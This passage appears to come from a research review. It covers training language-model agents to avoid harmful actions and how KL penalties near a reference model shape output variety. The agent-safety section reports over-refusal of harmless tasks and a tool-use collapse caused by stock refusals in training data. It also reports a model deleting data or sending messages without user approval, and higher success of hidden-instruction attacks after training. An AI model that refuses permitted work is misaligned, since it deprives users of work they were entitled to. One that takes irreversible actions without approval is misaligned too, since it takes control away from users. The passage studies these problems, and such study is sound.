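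Failed attempts also wasted only computing time, because the agents had no network access and the checker rejected wrong proofs. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced nothing. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many by proofs that OpenAI had released that month. There is little reason to penalise attempts for being unfamiliar when they can waste only money and a reliable check rejects the bad ones.

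### Training agents to avoid labelled harm

Some recent studies have trained language-model agents to avoid harmful actions and also measured how well the agents did harmless tasks. These methods penalise actions that a person, a program or another model has labelled as harmful, or reward safer alternatives. They don't penalise novelty, so any drop in performance on harmless tasks is only indirect evidence of the drop that blanket pessimism would cause. In *RLVP*, described earlier, for example, the penalty greatly reduced harmful actions without a clear drop in tasks solved.

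Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained three open models to plan, write out a safety check when they judged one necessary, and then act or refuse. Each model made four attempts at every training task. A language model compared the attempts in pairs and chose the safer and more appropriate one from each pair. Attempts that won more comparisons earned more reward. The training also rewarded correct formatting and discouraged long outputs.

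The researchers tested the models on AgentHarm, a set of tasks not used for training. It pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs only in intent. Separating the two with a penalty on unfamiliar actions would be difficult, because the steps can be equally familiar in both.

| Model, before → after training | Score on harmful tasks (lower is better) | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks not refused | Approximate score on all harmless tasks |
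|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.44 → 0.61 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that a refused task scores zero. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved on both harm and usefulness. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became slightly less harmful but refused many more harmless tasks. Before training, Phi-4 refused almost half of the harmless tasks. Training made it much more useful but somewhat more harmful. On a separate test of hidden malicious instructions, the success rate of attacks on Phi-4 rose from 28% to 39% after training.

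Agarwal and colleagues report reducing harmful behaviour by up to 50% while preserving or improving performance on harmless tasks. The 50% figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B alone. On another benchmark's harmless tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's completion rate rose from 44% to 85%. They attribute this rise to the model no longer getting stuck in endless reasoning, so some of the gain in usefulness had little to do with safety.

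They also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same instructions and refusal option without training them. GPT-4o's score on harmful tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and it began refusing 19% of the harmless ones. GPT-5's score on harmful tasks fell from 0.11 to 0.06, and it refused 24% of the harmless ones.

An agent can also stay safe by asking for confirmation instead of refusing. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled as only reading data, making a change that can be corrected, or doing something irreversible. A program replays each session and checks that the user approved every irreversible action. On the main test, an untrained Qwen3-4B deleted something or sent a message without approval 94 times in total.

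After Qwen3-4B was trained on examples of good behaviour, its task success rate rose from 53% to 99% on that test, from 52% to 81% on new kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The models learned to ask before using the irreversible tools they had trained on, but asked much less often with unfamiliar tools, apparently because they had linked asking to the tools' names. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

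Kovalenko and Redchych then tried two methods of penalising labelled mistakes at the exact point where they occurred. Neither method, nor training on pairs of good and bad actions, did better on the new tasks or in the shop than further training on good examples alone. This fits with the benefit Li and Shi saw from scripted demonstrations.

Their clearest example of lost usefulness came from training data rather than a penalty. Public collections of tool-use examples contain many stock refusals, and a model trained on these collections became reluctant to use tools. Its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, although its results in the simulated office looked perfect. Removing the refusals from the training data brought accuracy back up to 84.8%. A designer who tested a cautious agent only on tasks like those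 in its log could overlook a similar loss.

Labels can also apply to the requests and tools an agent encounters. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts both into benign, malicious and sensitive, and trains the agent to respond to each accordingly. An unfamiliar tool that does what it claims would be labelled benign, so nothing in this scheme discourages the agent from using it. A blanket penalty on unfamiliar actions would deprive the agent of such tools, but these studies don't measure that loss.

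### Variety near a reference model

Move 37 and the Erdős proofs depended on a system trying something unusual, so it matters whether keeping a model close to a reference model makes its solutions less varied. Several recent papers find that reinforcement learning itself narrows a model's answers and that a KL penalty slows the narrowing.

The narrowing reinforces itself because, when two methods solve a problem equally well, the model will happen to use one more often, earn more reward with it, and so use it even more. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified problem with a fixed list of options, that two standard training algorithms without a KL penalty end up using a single option if the training steps are small enough. The KL penalty works against this because, in the ideal solution to the penalised problem, answers with equal rewards keep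 the relative frequencies they had in the reference model.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar result and also describes the penalty's drawbacks. The variety of the output keeps falling without the penalty. Adding it preserves some variety but makes the model less accurate on its training problems, and can hold back a model that was weak to begin with. The KL formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β at 0.25, a model that was right 40% of the time would reach 97%, but one that was right 1% of the time would reach only 36%.

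Other work gives reason to doubt that the usual penalty protects variety well. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that the standard form of the KL divergence tends to make a model settle on one kind of answer. Suppose a reference model uses 100 methods equally often. A policy that always uses one of them has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, while a policy that always uses a method the reference model tries once in a million attempts has a divergence of 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore much smaller for abandoning 99 familiar methods than for adopting one that is almost new.

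*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that converge on a few solutions and rarely produce other valid ones. As training continues, the models become less likely to get at least one correct answer in several attempts. The objective the paper analyses already includes a KL penalty, so the penalty may not be enough by itself to prevent this.

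Even when the penalty works as intended, it keeps equally rewarded methods in the same proportions as in the reference model. If the reference model uses one correct method 20% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the second remains 200 times rarer after training. These papers also study reasoning and planning problems, so they don't show how varied an agent's commands would be.

A model can move further if the reference changes during training, as it does in the off-policy methods described earlier. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) updates the reference periodically so that the model can move meaningfully away from where it started. Suppose training doubles the frequency of some behaviour ten times, from 0.01% to about 10%, and the reference is updated after each doubling. The chi-squared divergence never exceeds about 0.05 in any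 round, but the total divergence from the original model reaches about 100.
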